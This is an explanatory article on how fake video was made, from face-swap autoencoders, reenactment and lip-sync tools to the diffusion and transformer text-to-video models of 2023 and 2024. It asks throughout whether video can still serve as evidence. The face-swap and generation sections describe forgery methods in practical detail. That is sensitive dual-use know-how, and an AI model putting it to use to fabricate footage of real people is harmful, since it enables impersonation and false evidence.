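# Text-to-video models of 2023 and 2024 and the credibility of video as evidence

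## How fake video was made before text-to-video models

A text-to-video model is an AI system that generates a video clip from a written description, called a prompt. Research groups showed the first capable ones in 2022. Over the next two years, companies such as Runway, OpenAI, Google and Kuaishou built commercial versions, and several laboratories released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The clips of 2023 and 2024 were short, mostly silent and often visibly wrong. They are now outdated. Google's Veo 3 added sound in May 2025, and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, released in July 2026, generates 30 seconds in one go. But in 2023 and 2024 people first became able to make a video of almost any scene by describing it, without a camera or existing footage. People had already worried about fake faces. Now they worried about everything else in the frame too,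 and began to ask whether video could still serve as evidence.

Film studios could already build whole scenes with computer graphics, but this took a great deal of skilled labour. With free software, an ordinary person could make face-manipulation video, which is real footage in which software has swapped, re-animated or lip-synced a face. Bohacek and Farid (2024), in *Human Action CLIPs*, class such videos as impersonation and put clips that a model makes from scratch to match a prompt in a separate category. This second category is fully generated video, in which a model has produced every pixel and there is no underlying recording, a difference that matters for evidence.

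### Swapping a face

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit user who was putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos at the end of 2017 (Mirsky and Lee, 2020, *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*). Free programs such as FakeApp, faceswap and DeepFaceLab soon let anyone do the same. Most of them used the same method, which Li, Yang and colleagues call the basic DeepFake maker in *Celeb-DF* (2019).

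A face swap needs footage of the person in the base video, which the forger wants to alter, and of the donor, who supplies the new face. Software finds the face in each frame of both videos, marks landmarks such as the eyebrows and the lower lip, and uses them to rotate, scale and crop every face to a standard position. This produces two sets of small, aligned face images. The two people do not need to make the same expressions. *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020), the paper on what was then the dominant program, describes a method that requires only one video of each person.

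The next step is to train an autoencoder, a network with an encoder that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from that list. Face swapping uses one encoder for both people's faces and two decoders, one that rebuilds only the base person and one that rebuilds only the donor. Training adjusts all three parts until the rebuilt portraits match the originals. Because both decoders use the encoder's numbers, those numbers come to describe what the two sets of faces share, such as pose and lighting, while each decoder stores the appearance of its own person.

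To make the swap, the forger takes a frame of the base video, encodes the face in it, and runs the result through the donor's decoder. The decoder produces the donor's face with the base person's expression, at the same angle. The program repeats this for every frame. In practice, the encoder and decoder do not divide the work perfectly. Petrov's team found that the simple design carried over too little of the base video's lighting, and they built a second, more complicated one to fix that.

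The decoder produces only a small square picture of a face, so the last step is to put it back into the frame. The program warps the picture to the original position, trims it with a mask, matches the skin colour and smooths the seam. Many early fakes failed at this step. In 2019, Li and colleagues saw blurry faces only 64 or 128 pixels across, visible borders, mismatched colour, parts of the original face showing through, and flicker between frames. To fix these faults, they made the faces 256 pixels across, varied the colours during training, drew better masks, and smoothed the landmarks over time so that the face stopped jittering. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) report in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that masks ending at the eyebrows could leave a person with two pairs of eyebrows. Blending the whole face into the frame produced an average of the two people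 that looked like neither, so they blended only a narrow band along the edge.

A forger with one victim needed little computing power. Training on one pair of people took about a day on a single graphics processor, and DeepFaceLab could run on a machine with 2 GB of graphics memory. But each new pair required training again. To make its dataset, Dolhansky's team at Facebook trained 6,683 pairs on more than 800 processors, using 18 processor-years in total. Newer methods of the time needed only brief extra training for each new person.

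### Moving a face and its mouth

Reenactment changes a person's facial expressions in a video, whereas a face swap changes who appears in it. *Face2Face* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2020), first presented in 2016, describes a system that transfers an actor's expressions from an ordinary webcam to the face in an existing YouTube clip in real time. The program first fits a three-dimensional model of the target's head to earlier footage of that person. It then tracks the actor, transfers the changes in expression to the model, estimates the light in the scene and draws the altered face over the original. To fill in the inside of the mouth, it finds the closest matching frame in the target's footage and warps it to fit. The method therefore works only if the target has opened their mouth in enough different ways on camera.

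Lip-syncing alters even less of the picture. Wav2Lip, which Prajwal, Namboodiri and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need for Speech to Lip*, takes a video of someone talking and a new soundtrack. It hides the lower half of the face in each frame, then redraws it with a mouth that fits the new words. Timing is the hard part, because viewers can notice a mismatch of a twentieth to a tenth of a second. Earlier systems learned mainly by comparing whole faces with the originals, and the lips made up less than 4% of that comparison, so errors in the lips had little effect on training. Prajwal's group added a second network, already trained on real videos to detect whether lips and sound match, which penalised the generator for badly timed mouths. This network was 91% accurate, against 56% for the equivalent part of an earlier system. Wav2Lip worked on speakers it had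 not been trained on, and the group released the code.

### The recording underneath

Dolhansky's team writes that a face swap changes only the identity of the person in the base video. Reenactment and lip-syncing leave even the identity unchanged. The place, the event, the crowd and the camera movement come from the base video, and none of these tools could supply them. A forger who wanted to show a minister at a riot needed footage of a riot in which someone who looked roughly like the minister stood close to the camera.

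The software failed or left strong artifacts unless the face looked almost straight at the camera, so Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) had to screen their clips for *FaceForensics++* manually. Tracking failed if the head turned more than 45 degrees or a hand was in front of the face. Dolhansky's team matched people of similar appearance because the swaps came out better.

If no footage of an event existed, a forger could stage it. Mirsky and Lee note that a forger can film a look-alike and transfer the victim's face onto that body. They also foresaw that doctored surveillance footage could be planted as evidence in a trial. Staging still required a location, a camera and a willing double. Larger events were harder to stage, and it was impractical to stage a flood or a crowd of ten thousand for one face swap.

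A face-manipulation video still contained real footage. A checker who found the base video could expose the fake by comparing the two, though finding it was never guaranteed, since a forger could film the base video privately. This comparison is impossible with a fully generated clip because it has no original.

Researchers meanwhile built their idea of fake video around the face. Three datasets that became standard for training and testing detectors show how thoroughly.

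| Dataset | Real clips | Fake clips | Origin of the real clips | What the fakes change | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ (2019) | 1,000 | 4,000 | YouTube | Identity or expression | Rössler and colleagues |
| Celeb-DF (2019) | 590 | 5,639 | YouTube interviews with 59 celebrities | Identity | Li and colleagues |
| DFDC (2020) | 23,654 | 104,500 | Paid actors | Identity, sometimes the voice | Dolhansky and colleagues |

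FaceForensics++ began with three manipulation methods and 3,000 fakes and later grew to four methods and 4,000 fakes. It included both face swaps and reenactments, and viewers already made many mistakes when judging its still frames. Celeb-DF was a response to the complaint that fakes in earlier datasets looked so much worse than those on the internet that a detector's high score on them meant little. DFDC was by far the largest dataset. Facebook filmed 3,426 people who had agreed to have their faces altered, in ordinary rooms and outdoors, though the finished set lists only 960 of them. The rules of the accompanying public competition defined a deepfake narrowly, as a face swapped using a neural network, and clips in which the team had replaced a voice did not count.

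Mirsky and Lee used a wider definition, "believable media generated by a deep neural network," and included a category for people synthesised from nothing. They then set that category aside because it had no clear attack goal. This was reasonable in 2020, since an invented face in a still picture threatens nobody in particular and no system could yet invent a believable event around it. But researchers kept leaving the category out after this reason no longer held. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Celeb-DF++*, expanded the older collection to 53,196 fakes made with 22 methods, and every one is a swap, a reenactment or a talking face. When Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) compared datasets for *DF26*, their own collection of generated speakers, they marked FaceForensics++, DFDC and Celeb-DF as containing no full-scene generation. Detectors trained on these sets had learned only from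 altered faces.

### Making a picture out of noise

Full-scene generation comes in two forms. A text-to-video model starts from a prompt alone. In image-to-video, the user also supplies a still picture, usually as the first frame, and the model generates what happens next. That picture can be a photograph of a real person or street, so image-to-video can still start from a real target, as older methods did, but it doesn't need video footage.

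Most of these systems are diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and a network that does this well enough can start from pure noise and produce a new picture. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) introduced the method that made this practical.

Take a photograph and add a little random noise to every pixel. Do it again, a thousand times over, until only static remains. This half of the process needs no learning, and a shortcut gives the picture at any chosen step directly, as a weighted mix of the photograph and one helping of noise. With the settings Ho's group used, the mix at step 500 is roughly 0.28 parts photograph to 0.96 parts noise, and by step 1,000 the photograph's weight is below 0.01. The network sees the mixture and the step number, and has to say what noise went in. Its training consists of making this quantity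 small:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\left\|\,\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t\right)\right\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $x_0$ is the photograph, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $t$ is the step, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's guess at the noise. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the two weights and falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises. The formula measures the squared distance between the true noise and the guess, averaged over many photographs, steps and random draws.

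To generate an image, the program starts with static and runs the noise-adding process backwards. At each step the network estimates the noise, and the program subtracts a small part of that estimate, adds a little fresh randomness and repeats. The steps have to be small because an estimate made from near-total static is vague. Early steps can settle roughly where the light and dark areas lie, and later steps fill in edges and texture. Different static leads to a different picture. In 2020 this method produced images of churches and bedrooms at 256 by 256 pixels. It used a U-Net, the type of convolutional network that also did the denoising in most video models of 2023.

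A diffusion model's formula has no term for a face, and the model does not start from a base image. It learned what churches look like from photographs of churches, but the picture it returns is not an altered version of any of them. It only needs training on enough pictures of similar events, whereas a face swapper needs a recording of the event itself.

Early diffusion models were slow to train and run. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, estimated that training the strongest models of the day took 150 to 1,000 days on one graphics processor, and that making 50,000 pictures took about five days. Much of that computation went into detail too fine for anyone to see. They proposed compressing the picture first with an autoencoder, the same kind of network that swaps faces. Its encoder shrinks the picture to a smaller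 grid of numbers, called the latent. The model adds and removes noise only on the latent, and the decoder then turns the result into pixels in a single pass. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a 512-by-512 picture becomes a 64-by-64 grid, with one sixty-fourth as many positions to process. The saving matters more for video, since two seconds at eight frames a second requires sixteen pictures.

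To make the picture follow a prompt, Rombach's group used a second network to turn the text into a series of vectors, roughly one per word or piece of a word. They then added layers to the U-Net that use these vectors through a mechanism called cross-attention. For each position in the latent, these layers calculate how relevant each word is and mix in information from the words in proportion. In "a red bus in the snow", the positions that are turning into the bus can draw heavily on "red" and the background on "snow". Training is the same as before, except that every picture now comes with its caption.

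A network trained this way often follows the caption only loosely. The usual cure is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, who tested it on images with category labels rather than sentences. During training the label or caption sometimes goes missing at random, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without instructions. When generating, the program asks it for both guesses at every step and exaggerates the difference between them:

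$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z)$$

In this formula, $z$ is the noisy picture or latent and $c$ is the prompt. When $w$ is zero, the network follows the prompt in the ordinary way. Raising $w$ moves the result away from what the network would have produced without a prompt and towards whatever is most distinctive of the prompt, but it also makes the samples less varied. *Generative Models*, a text from 2026, still describes this as a trade-off between agreement with the prompt and diversity. The trade-off matters when judging the range of a video model, because a setting that makes each clip more convincing also makes the clips more alike.

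### The systems of 2022

Several systems applied these ideas, or rival ones, to video in 2022. CogVideo, an open release that took prompts in Chinese, did not use diffusion. According to *FETV* (2023), a benchmark paper, it turned video into a sequence of discrete tokens and predicted them with transformers, the network type behind language models, starting with a few keyframes and then filling in the frames between. Of CogVideo's 9.4 billion parameters, 6 billion came from an existing image generator. The developers added attention layers for time alongside the existing ones for space, with a learned weight to balance the two, according to *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025), and trained the model on 5.4 million captioned clips of 160 by 160 pixels. Meta's Make-A-Video did not need captioned video. It learned what things look like and what they are called from captioned pictures,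 and how they move from video without captions (Singer, Polyak and colleagues, *Make-A-Video*, 2022). Further networks then filled in frames and raised the resolution. Google's Imagen Video was a diffusion model with a U-Net extended to cover time as well as space. Google's Phenaki could follow a series of prompts telling a story, but *A Survey of AI Text-to-Image and AI Text-to-Video Generators* (2023) judged that it managed only simple movements and lacked fine detail. Hardly anyone outside the laboratories could try these systems. Google withheld Imagen Video over the risk of misuse, and Meta published a paper and sample clips for Make-A-Video without the model. Anyone could download CogVideo, but running it used about 24 GB of graphics memory, as much as the largest consumer cards had at the time.

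## How the open models of 2023 turned image generators into video generators

CogVideo had extended an image generator to video. In 2023 building a video model this way became much cheaper because developers could start from Stable Diffusion, the public version of the latent diffusion model from Rombach's group. Stable Diffusion already turned captions into convincing pictures, but it had no way to relate one picture to the next. A user who asked it sixteen times for a dog running on a beach got a different dog on a different beach each time.

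### Adding time to an image model

Most developers of open models solved this by keeping Stable Diffusion's layers and putting new ones in between. *Align your Latents* (Blattmann, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest account of this method and uses it to build a model called Video LDM. The old layers are spatial layers, which mix information between parts of one picture. The new ones are temporal layers, which mix information between frames so that the frames agree.

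Suppose a clip has 16 frames. The encoder compresses each frame separately, and a spatial layer processes the 16 latents as if they were unrelated pictures. The program then regroups the numbers. For every position in the picture, it collects the values at that position in all 16 frames, and a temporal layer processes each of these sequences. Afterwards the program sorts the numbers back into pictures for the next spatial layer, and so on through the U-Net. Video LDM blends the two results:

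$$z_{\text{out}}=\alpha z+(1-\alpha)z'$$

Here $z$ is the output of the spatial layer, $z'$ is the output of the temporal layer, and $\alpha$ is a learned weight between 0 and 1. Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 switches the temporal layers off and leaves an ordinary image generator.

The two common types of temporal layer are temporal convolution and temporal attention. Temporal convolution combines each frame with its nearest neighbours, always using the same learned weights. Temporal attention compares each frame with all the others and calculates from their content how much to take from each, so the first frame can affect the last one directly. In *AnimateDiff*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that convolution alone made all the frames the same, whereas attention produced movement. Blattmann's group found that convolution and attention together worked better than attention alone on driving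 footage, as measured by the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), a score for how far the statistics of generated clips lie from those of real ones. Each group made only one such comparison, on its own model, and most developers used both types.

Training works as it does for pictures, except that the program adds noise to every frame of a captioned clip and the network estimates the noise in all of them. Blattmann's group first adjusted the spatial layers briefly on single video frames, because Stable Diffusion had learned from pictures of a different size. They then froze those layers and trained only the temporal ones. Starting from an image model improved the results considerably. A small driving model trained entirely on video had an FVD of 1,155, against 534 for the version that began with pictures.

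The captioned clips usually came from WebVid-10M, a collection of 10.7 million short videos from stock-footage sites, about 52,000 hours in all. There were billions of captioned pictures available, far more than the clips. But, as with Make-A-Video, the model had already learned from pictures what things look like, and needed the clips mainly to learn movement. Video LDM could therefore make a clip in the style of an oil painting, although WebVid consists of ordinary real-life footage.

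### From ModelScopeT2V to VideoCrafter

Alibaba's ModelScopeT2V was the first of these models that the public could use. *ModelScope Text-to-Video Technical Report* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the first open-source diffusion-based text-to-video model. The model has 1.7 billion parameters, including the text encoder and autoencoder, and about 0.5 billion of them are in temporal layers. The spatial layers came from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

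Each main block of its U-Net contains four temporal convolutions and two temporal attention layers alongside the spatial ones. A single temporal convolution spans three frames. Wang's group wrote that four in a row span 81, apparently by multiplying, but each ordinary convolution after the first adds only two frames, so four span nine. Attention therefore has to connect frames that are further apart within a block. The temporal layers output zeros at the start of training, so the model initially produced good but unconnected pictures, and training gradually connected them.

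For each training example, the group took 16 frames from the middle square of a WebVid clip, at three frames a second, so each example covered about five seconds. To keep the model from forgetting subjects that rarely appear in stock footage, they used one eighth of their processors to train on captioned pictures, treating each picture as a one-frame video. The finished model made 16 frames of 256 by 256 pixels, or two seconds of video at eight frames a second. Alibaba released the code and the weights and put up demonstration pages where anyone could type a prompt.

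Others soon built on ModelScopeT2V. ZeroScope started from its weights, and further training gave ZeroScope a widescreen format and removed the watermarks that ModelScopeT2V had picked up from its training clips. However, human raters in *FETV* gave ZeroScope's individual frames lower marks than ModelScopeT2V's, and Chen, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *VideoCrafter1*, saw flicker and visible noise in ZeroScope's videos, and sometimes a repeating grid in place of the subject.

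Video LDM made longer and sharper clips by dividing the work among three models. The first generates a few key frames, spread over almost four seconds. The second adds three new frames in each gap, then repeats the process. Eight key frames become 29 frames and then 113, enough for 4.7 seconds at 24 frames a second. The third enlarges the picture from 512 by 320 pixels to 2,048 by 1,280. It also has temporal layers, because enlarging each frame separately would add different detail to each one.

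The group trained another version on 683,060 clips of real driving, mostly on fairly empty highways. It could continue a drive for up to five minutes by using the last frames of one clip to start the next. That was much longer than any general model could produce in 2023, but this version worked only for driving scenes. Blattmann and colleagues wrote that their videos were "not indistinguishable from real content yet" and that later versions might be. They considered the model unsuitable for a product, partly because its training data was for research only. NVIDIA, where most of the group worked, did not release the weights.

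One of the researchers' experiments, which had more influence than the model itself, showed that a handful of photographs was enough to put a specific real object into an invented scene. They used a method called DreamBooth to teach Stable Diffusion to draw a particular cat from 11 photographs, then inserted temporal layers that they had trained on the ordinary version of the model. This produced a video of that cat walking, although the temporal layers had never processed a picture of it. They did the same with a building, a car, a frog and a teapot, using between 8 and 23 pictures of each.

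AnimateDiff turned this into a tool for hobbyists. By 2023 users of sites such as Civitai were sharing many versions of Stable Diffusion customised for particular styles or subjects. Guo's group trained one set of temporal layers, called a motion module. Users could insert it into any version based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without further training. Clips were usually 16 frames long and 512 pixels square. Users could also teach the module a camera movement, such as a zoom, from 20 to 50 example videos in one or two hours. With only five examples, it copied textures from the videos and the quality fell sharply. The group released the code and weights, and warned that people might use them for harmful content. Chen's group found that AnimateDiff worked poorly with the plain image model and well with a high-quality customised one, but that the customised model limited what the clip could show.

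VideoCrafter1, from Tencent and several universities, was meant to be a general open model with a sharper picture. Its developers added 10 million high-resolution videos to WebVid and trained in three steps, from 256 by 256 pixels up to 1,024 by 576. They also gave the network each clip's frame rate so that users could control the speed of movement. Clips still lasted only two seconds. Tencent released two sets of weights, one for text-to-video and one for image-to-video. In the image-to-video model, the U-Net uses both the prompt and a detailed description of the user's picture. An earlier open model, I2VGen-XL, had kept the general meaning of a picture but changed its details. VideoCrafter1 kept more of the details, though its developers admitted that it often failed and that faces had visible faults.

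| Model | Starting image model | Training video | Longest standard clip | Largest picture | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScopeT2V | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | WebVid, about 10 million clips | 16 frames | 256 × 256 | Yes |
| Video LDM | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1 | WebVid, 10.7 million clips | 113 frames | 2,048 × 1,280 | No |
| AnimateDiff | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | WebVid, about 10 million clips | 16 frames | 512 × 512 | Motion module |
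| VideoCrafter1 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | WebVid and 10 million other clips | 2 seconds | 1,024 × 576 | Yes |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 152 million filtered clips, then about 1 million better ones | 25 frames | 1,024 × 576 | Image-to-video only |

### Stable Video Diffusion

Stable Video Diffusion, the last model in the table, differed from Video LDM more in its training data than in its network. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion 2.1, released it in November 2023. Blattmann, Dockhorn and colleagues (2023) kept the design of Video LDM, including its 656 million temporal parameters, but trained all the layers instead of freezing the spatial ones. They argued that researchers had focused on how to arrange the layers and had hardly studied which videos to train on.

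"Stable Video Diffusion" divides training into three stages. The first is training on images, which Stable Diffusion 2.1 had already been through. The paper tests whether this stage helps by comparing two otherwise identical video models, one starting from the image weights and one with random spatial weights. Viewers preferred the first for both how the clips looked and how well they matched the prompt.

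The second stage teaches the model movement from a very large number of low-resolution clips. The group cut a collection of long videos into 577 million clips, which would take 212 years to watch. The first problem was hidden cuts within clips, because a model trained on them learns to produce cuts. The group ran a cut detector at three frame rates to catch slow fades as well as sudden changes, and found about four times as many clips as the videos' metadata indicated.

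There were too many clips to caption by hand, so software wrote three captions for each. One program described the middle frame, another described the video, and a language model combined the two descriptions. In a comparison, models trained on the middle-frame captions did best, which surprised the researchers. They used those captions half the time. A caption based on one frame can name a man and a horse but can't reliably describe how they are moving.

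The group then scored every clip in four ways and removed the worst:

- **Movement.** Optical flow estimates how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. The group removed the most static 25%.
- **On-screen text.** An early version of the model had produced videos full of writing. A text detector measured how much of the picture was covered, and the 25% with the most text went.
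- **Appearance.** A program that predicts how attractive people find a picture rated three frames of each clip. The lowest 25% went.
- **Match with the caption.** Another program measured how well the pictures fitted the description, and the group removed the lowest 50%.

This left 152 million clips, or 26% of the collection. If the four faults had been unrelated, only about 21% would have passed, so a clip with one fault was more likely to have others.

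The group used human preferences to set these thresholds. It took a random sample of 9.8 million clips, removed the worst 12.5%, 25% or 50% by one measure at a time, and trained an identical small model on each version. Every model made videos for the same 64 prompts. Viewers compared the videos in pairs, with about three votes on each pair, and the group turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Removing static clips did not give the best overall rating, because the model trained on unfiltered clips followed prompts better. The group removed the static clips anyway because it cared more about visual quality in this case.

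The group also tested whether filtering helped overall. A model trained on 2.3 million filtered clips beat one trained on all 9.8 million clips in the sample, for both quality and agreement with the prompt. It also beat models trained on WebVid and on a similar research collection, each about four times the size of the filtered set. Filtering still helped when the group compared models trained on 50 million filtered and 50 million unfiltered clips. Quantity mattered too, since the model trained on 50 million filtered clips beat the one trained on 2.3 million. Finally, the group gave three models the same extra training on 250,000 high-quality clips. The model previously trained on filtered video did best, followed by the one trained on unfiltered video and then the one that had skipped the second stage.

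Filtering consistently did better in these comparisons, but Stability AI ran them all itself and used only 64 prompts. The comparisons also measured what viewers liked rather than what they would believe. Security camera footage is often static and ugly, with the date and time printed across it, so much of it would probably have failed three of the four filters, as would many phone videos. Filtering made the model's output look more like advertisements and travel films and less like the rough footage that tends to matter as evidence.

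The third stage is a shorter round of training on about a million carefully selected clips at 1,024 by 576 pixels. The group added more noise at this stage because they had found that higher resolutions required it. They made a text-to-video model and two image-to-video models, one producing 14 frames and the other 25. The image-to-video models receive the user's picture both as a summary of its content, which replaces the prompt, and as a compressed copy, which goes in alongside the noise for every frame. Strong guidance oversaturated the colours, while weak guidance let the video drift from the picture, so the group used weak guidance for the first frame and increased it steadily towards the last.

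Working on latents made this affordable. A clip of 25 frames at 1,024 by 576 pixels has three colour values for every pixel:

$$25\times1{,}024\times576\times3=44{,}236{,}800$$

Shrinking each side by eight leaves 128 by 72 positions, with four numbers at each:

$$25\times128\times72\times4=921{,}600$$

The U-Net therefore handles 0.92 million values instead of 44.2 million, 48 times fewer. (The paper's appendix gives the height of the latent as 52, but 576 divided by 8 is 72, so this looks like a misprint.) The whole reduction comes from compressing individual frames, so 25 frames become 25 latents even if nothing moves.

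Stability AI released the code and weights of the two image-to-video models, but not those of the text-to-video model. *AIGCBench* (2024) tested the 25-frame version but could not measure how well its videos matched a text prompt, because the model did not accept one. The lack of text input was a small obstacle for users, who could make the first picture with an image generator or use a photograph.

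### Gen-2 and Pika

Most people who generated videos with AI in 2023 used online services rather than running a model themselves. Runway's Gen-2 worked in a web browser, and Pika worked through the chat service Discord. Neither company let researchers examine its model, so outsiders could only compare the videos the models produced.

In October 2023 Chen and colleagues published scores from EvalCrafter, a benchmark that several of them had helped to build. Gen-2 scored 67 for visual quality, Pika 64, VideoCrafter1 62 and ZeroScope 56. The gap was larger for consistency between frames, where the two commercial tools, Gen-2 and Pika, scored about 70 and VideoCrafter1 scored 60. Given these scores, the group's claim to have matched Pika's quality was generous. VideoCrafter1 did best at following the prompt. When the group gave the commercial tools a picture to animate, Pika stayed closest to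 it but added very little motion, while Gen-2 added more but sometimes drifted from the picture. Gen-2's text-to-video clips also looked too smooth.

A month later Blattmann and colleagues reported that viewers preferred the 25-frame version of Stable Video Diffusion to both Gen-2 and Pika. They tested 64 starting pictures, all from another Stability AI model, and asked only about visual quality. Gen-2's clips lasted four seconds and Pika's three, so the group shortened the longer clip in each pair. Stability AI was testing its own product, but the result suggests that by the end of 2023 a free model was at least close to the commercial ones at animating a picture. The test also shows that the visible labels on these clips were unreliable. Gen-2 had a setting to remove its watermark. Pika put a small one in the corner, and the group covered it with black pixels so that viewers would not know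 which clip was which.

### Why the clips flickered, froze and melted

The best-known video from an open model of this period shows the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti. A Reddit user made it with ModelScopeT2V and posted it in March 2023. The video is several very short scenes joined together. Smith is recognisable, but his face bulges and changes shape as he chews, his hands merge with the food, and the spaghetti seems to move by itself. People have used the same prompt to test new video models ever since.

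Several causes probably combined, the first being the small size of the picture. ModelScopeT2V works on a latent of only 32 by 32 positions. A face that takes up a third of the width gets about 11 positions across, and a finger eight pixels wide gets one. The decoder has to produce the finger from the four numbers at that position, and a small change in them can produce something else. The ratings in *FETV* fit this explanation. All four open models it tested did worst on people and animals and better on plants and scenery. The benchmark's developers attributed this to fine details such as faces and fingers, which are harder to learn than water or clouds. Videos of actions also did worse than videos with gentler changes.

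Movement made the problem worse. A temporal layer compares the same position in different frames, and at three frames a second a hand lifting a fork moves a long way between frames. The position that contains a knuckle in one frame may contain pasta in the next. To keep track of the hand, the network has to pass information repeatedly across each frame through the spatial layers and then between frames through the temporal ones. The training formula does not help much either, because it measures only the error in the estimated noise, and a sixth finger adds little to that error if the colours and edges are about right.

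Smith's face also changes from one scene to the next because the user generated each scene separately, from different noise, with only the prompt in common. Smith's likeness probably came from captioned photographs, while the chewing came from stock footage of other people.

While building Video LDM, Blattmann and colleagues traced flicker to Stable Diffusion's decoder, which was trained on single images and turns each latent into pixels without reference to the others. Two almost identical latents can produce slightly different textures, so the surface seems to shimmer when the frames play in order. This happens even when the program only compresses and restores a real video. Blattmann's group added temporal layers to the decoder and trained them on video. This reduced the FVD between real and restored clips from 391 to 33 on driving footage and roughly halved it on WebVid. Wang's group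 left the decoder of ModelScopeT2V unchanged.

A good decoder cannot make up for a lack of training on movement. Text2Video-Zero, another model in the *FETV* tests, animates Stable Diffusion's pictures without having been trained on any video. It scored highest of the four models for individual frames (4.11 out of 5) and by far the lowest for continuity (2.04).

Many other clips hardly moved. Before filtering, Stability AI's collection contained so many static scenes that the distribution of movement had a peak at zero, and a model trained on such clips learns to make more of them. Frames are also easier to keep consistent when little moves. Chen's group encouraged large movements during training and found that they brought more errors between frames. Image-to-video models are probably even more prone to stillness, since Stable Video Diffusion receives a copy of the starting picture for every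 frame. Its developers removed the most static quarter of their clips and added a control for the amount of movement, but still listed too little motion among its limitations.

The watermarks came from the training data. Stock-footage sites print their logos across preview videos, WebVid is full of these previews, and the models learned the logos as part of what a video looks like. Guo's group demonstrated this with AnimateDiff. Before training the motion module, they trained a small, separate set of layers on single WebVid frames to capture the look of the footage, including the logo. As they reduced the influence of those layers during generation, the watermark faded and the picture improved.

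A ghostly logo was a reliable sign of a fake in 2023, but it came from one training dataset, WebVid, and ZeroScope removed it with some extra training. Developers kept using WebVid after that, and the *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) lists it as the training data for VideoCrafter2, released in 2024. Flicker was an equally poor long-term test because developers had already found a way to reduce it.

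Length was harder to fix. Stable Video Diffusion generates all its frames together, so each extra frame adds a full latent that the network must hold in memory and process at every step. Video LDM could stretch a text-to-video clip to 30 seconds, but the method was fragile and the quality fell. Stability AI's researchers wrote that generating many frames at once took too many computing resources for long videos, and suggested either making a very rough version of the whole video first or building an encoder specifically for video.

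## How the transformer models of 2024 produced longer and steadier video

OpenAI announced Sora, a model with an encoder of this kind, on 15 February 2024, three months after Stable Video Diffusion came out. It published a page of sample clips and said that the model could generate up to a minute of video. The general open models of 2023 made clips of about two to five seconds.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Sora

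OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes the design without equations or test scores. One network compresses the video in both space and time, and a matching decoder turns the result back into pixels. The program cuts the compressed video into spacetime patches, small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a short time. Each patch becomes one token, the unit a transformer processes, much like a piece of a word in a language model.

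Sora is a diffusion transformer. It removes noise step by step, as the models of 2023 did, but uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. During training it receives noisy patches and a caption, and learns to predict the clean patches. To generate a clip, it starts with a grid of pure noise patches, whose dimensions set the clip's width, height and length. A grid one frame deep produces a still picture.

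Earlier developers had usually cropped their training videos to one shape, as Wang's group did when it kept only the middle square of each clip. OpenAI trained Sora on videos in their original shapes and lengths. A version it trained on square crops for comparison sometimes left the subject partly outside the frame. Sora could make widescreen video of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and vertical video of 1,080 by 1,920, the shape recorded by a phone held upright.

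On the launch page for *Sora*, OpenAI credited the steadiness of the clips to the number of frames the model processes together. A person who walks behind something can come out the other side looking the same. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that this worked "often, though not always". The model could also start from a photograph, continue an existing video forwards or backwards, and join two unrelated videos with an invented transition.

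OpenAI admitted that glass did not shatter properly in Sora's videos, objects appeared from nowhere, and long clips became incoherent. Sora could mix up left and right and had trouble following a described camera path. It was also unreliable at depicting eating. OpenAI's report lists a man leaving bite marks in a burger among the model's abilities, but the launch page warns that a cookie might have no bite mark after someone bites it. Such errors continued after Sora's first version. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026) still lists inconsistent gravity and implausible collisions as frequent faults of video models.

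OpenAI's report on Sora leaves out "model and implementation details". It doesn't give the number of parameters, the source of the training videos, the computing power used or the amount of compression. For most of 2024, the evidence for Sora's abilities was a set of clips that OpenAI had chosen. Outsiders couldn't check whether these clips were typical, because at first only safety testers and some artists, designers and filmmakers had access. OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT users in the United States and Canada on 9 December 2024, and that version made clips of at most 20 seconds.

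### Compressing time as well as space

Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University released CogVideoX in August 2024 and published the details of its design, which is similar to Sora's. It is a diffusion model, unlike the CogVideo of 2022, despite the similar name.

Stable Video Diffusion had compressed each frame separately. *CogVideoX* (Yang, Teng and colleagues, 2024) describes an encoder that shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight, as before, but also merges every four frames into one. It encodes the first frame separately and uses only current and earlier frames to encode the rest. It can therefore treat a photograph as a one-frame video, which let the group train on pictures and clips together.

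Merging frames also reduced flicker. The group compressed and restored real videos, then measured the average difference between neighbouring frames. Real movement also makes frames differ, so a perfect encoder would not score zero. An encoder that handled each frame separately scored 93.2, while the new one scored 86.3 and had slightly better overall accuracy. When the group tried stronger compression, shrinking each side by a factor of 16 and merging eight frames, it could hardly get the encoder to train.

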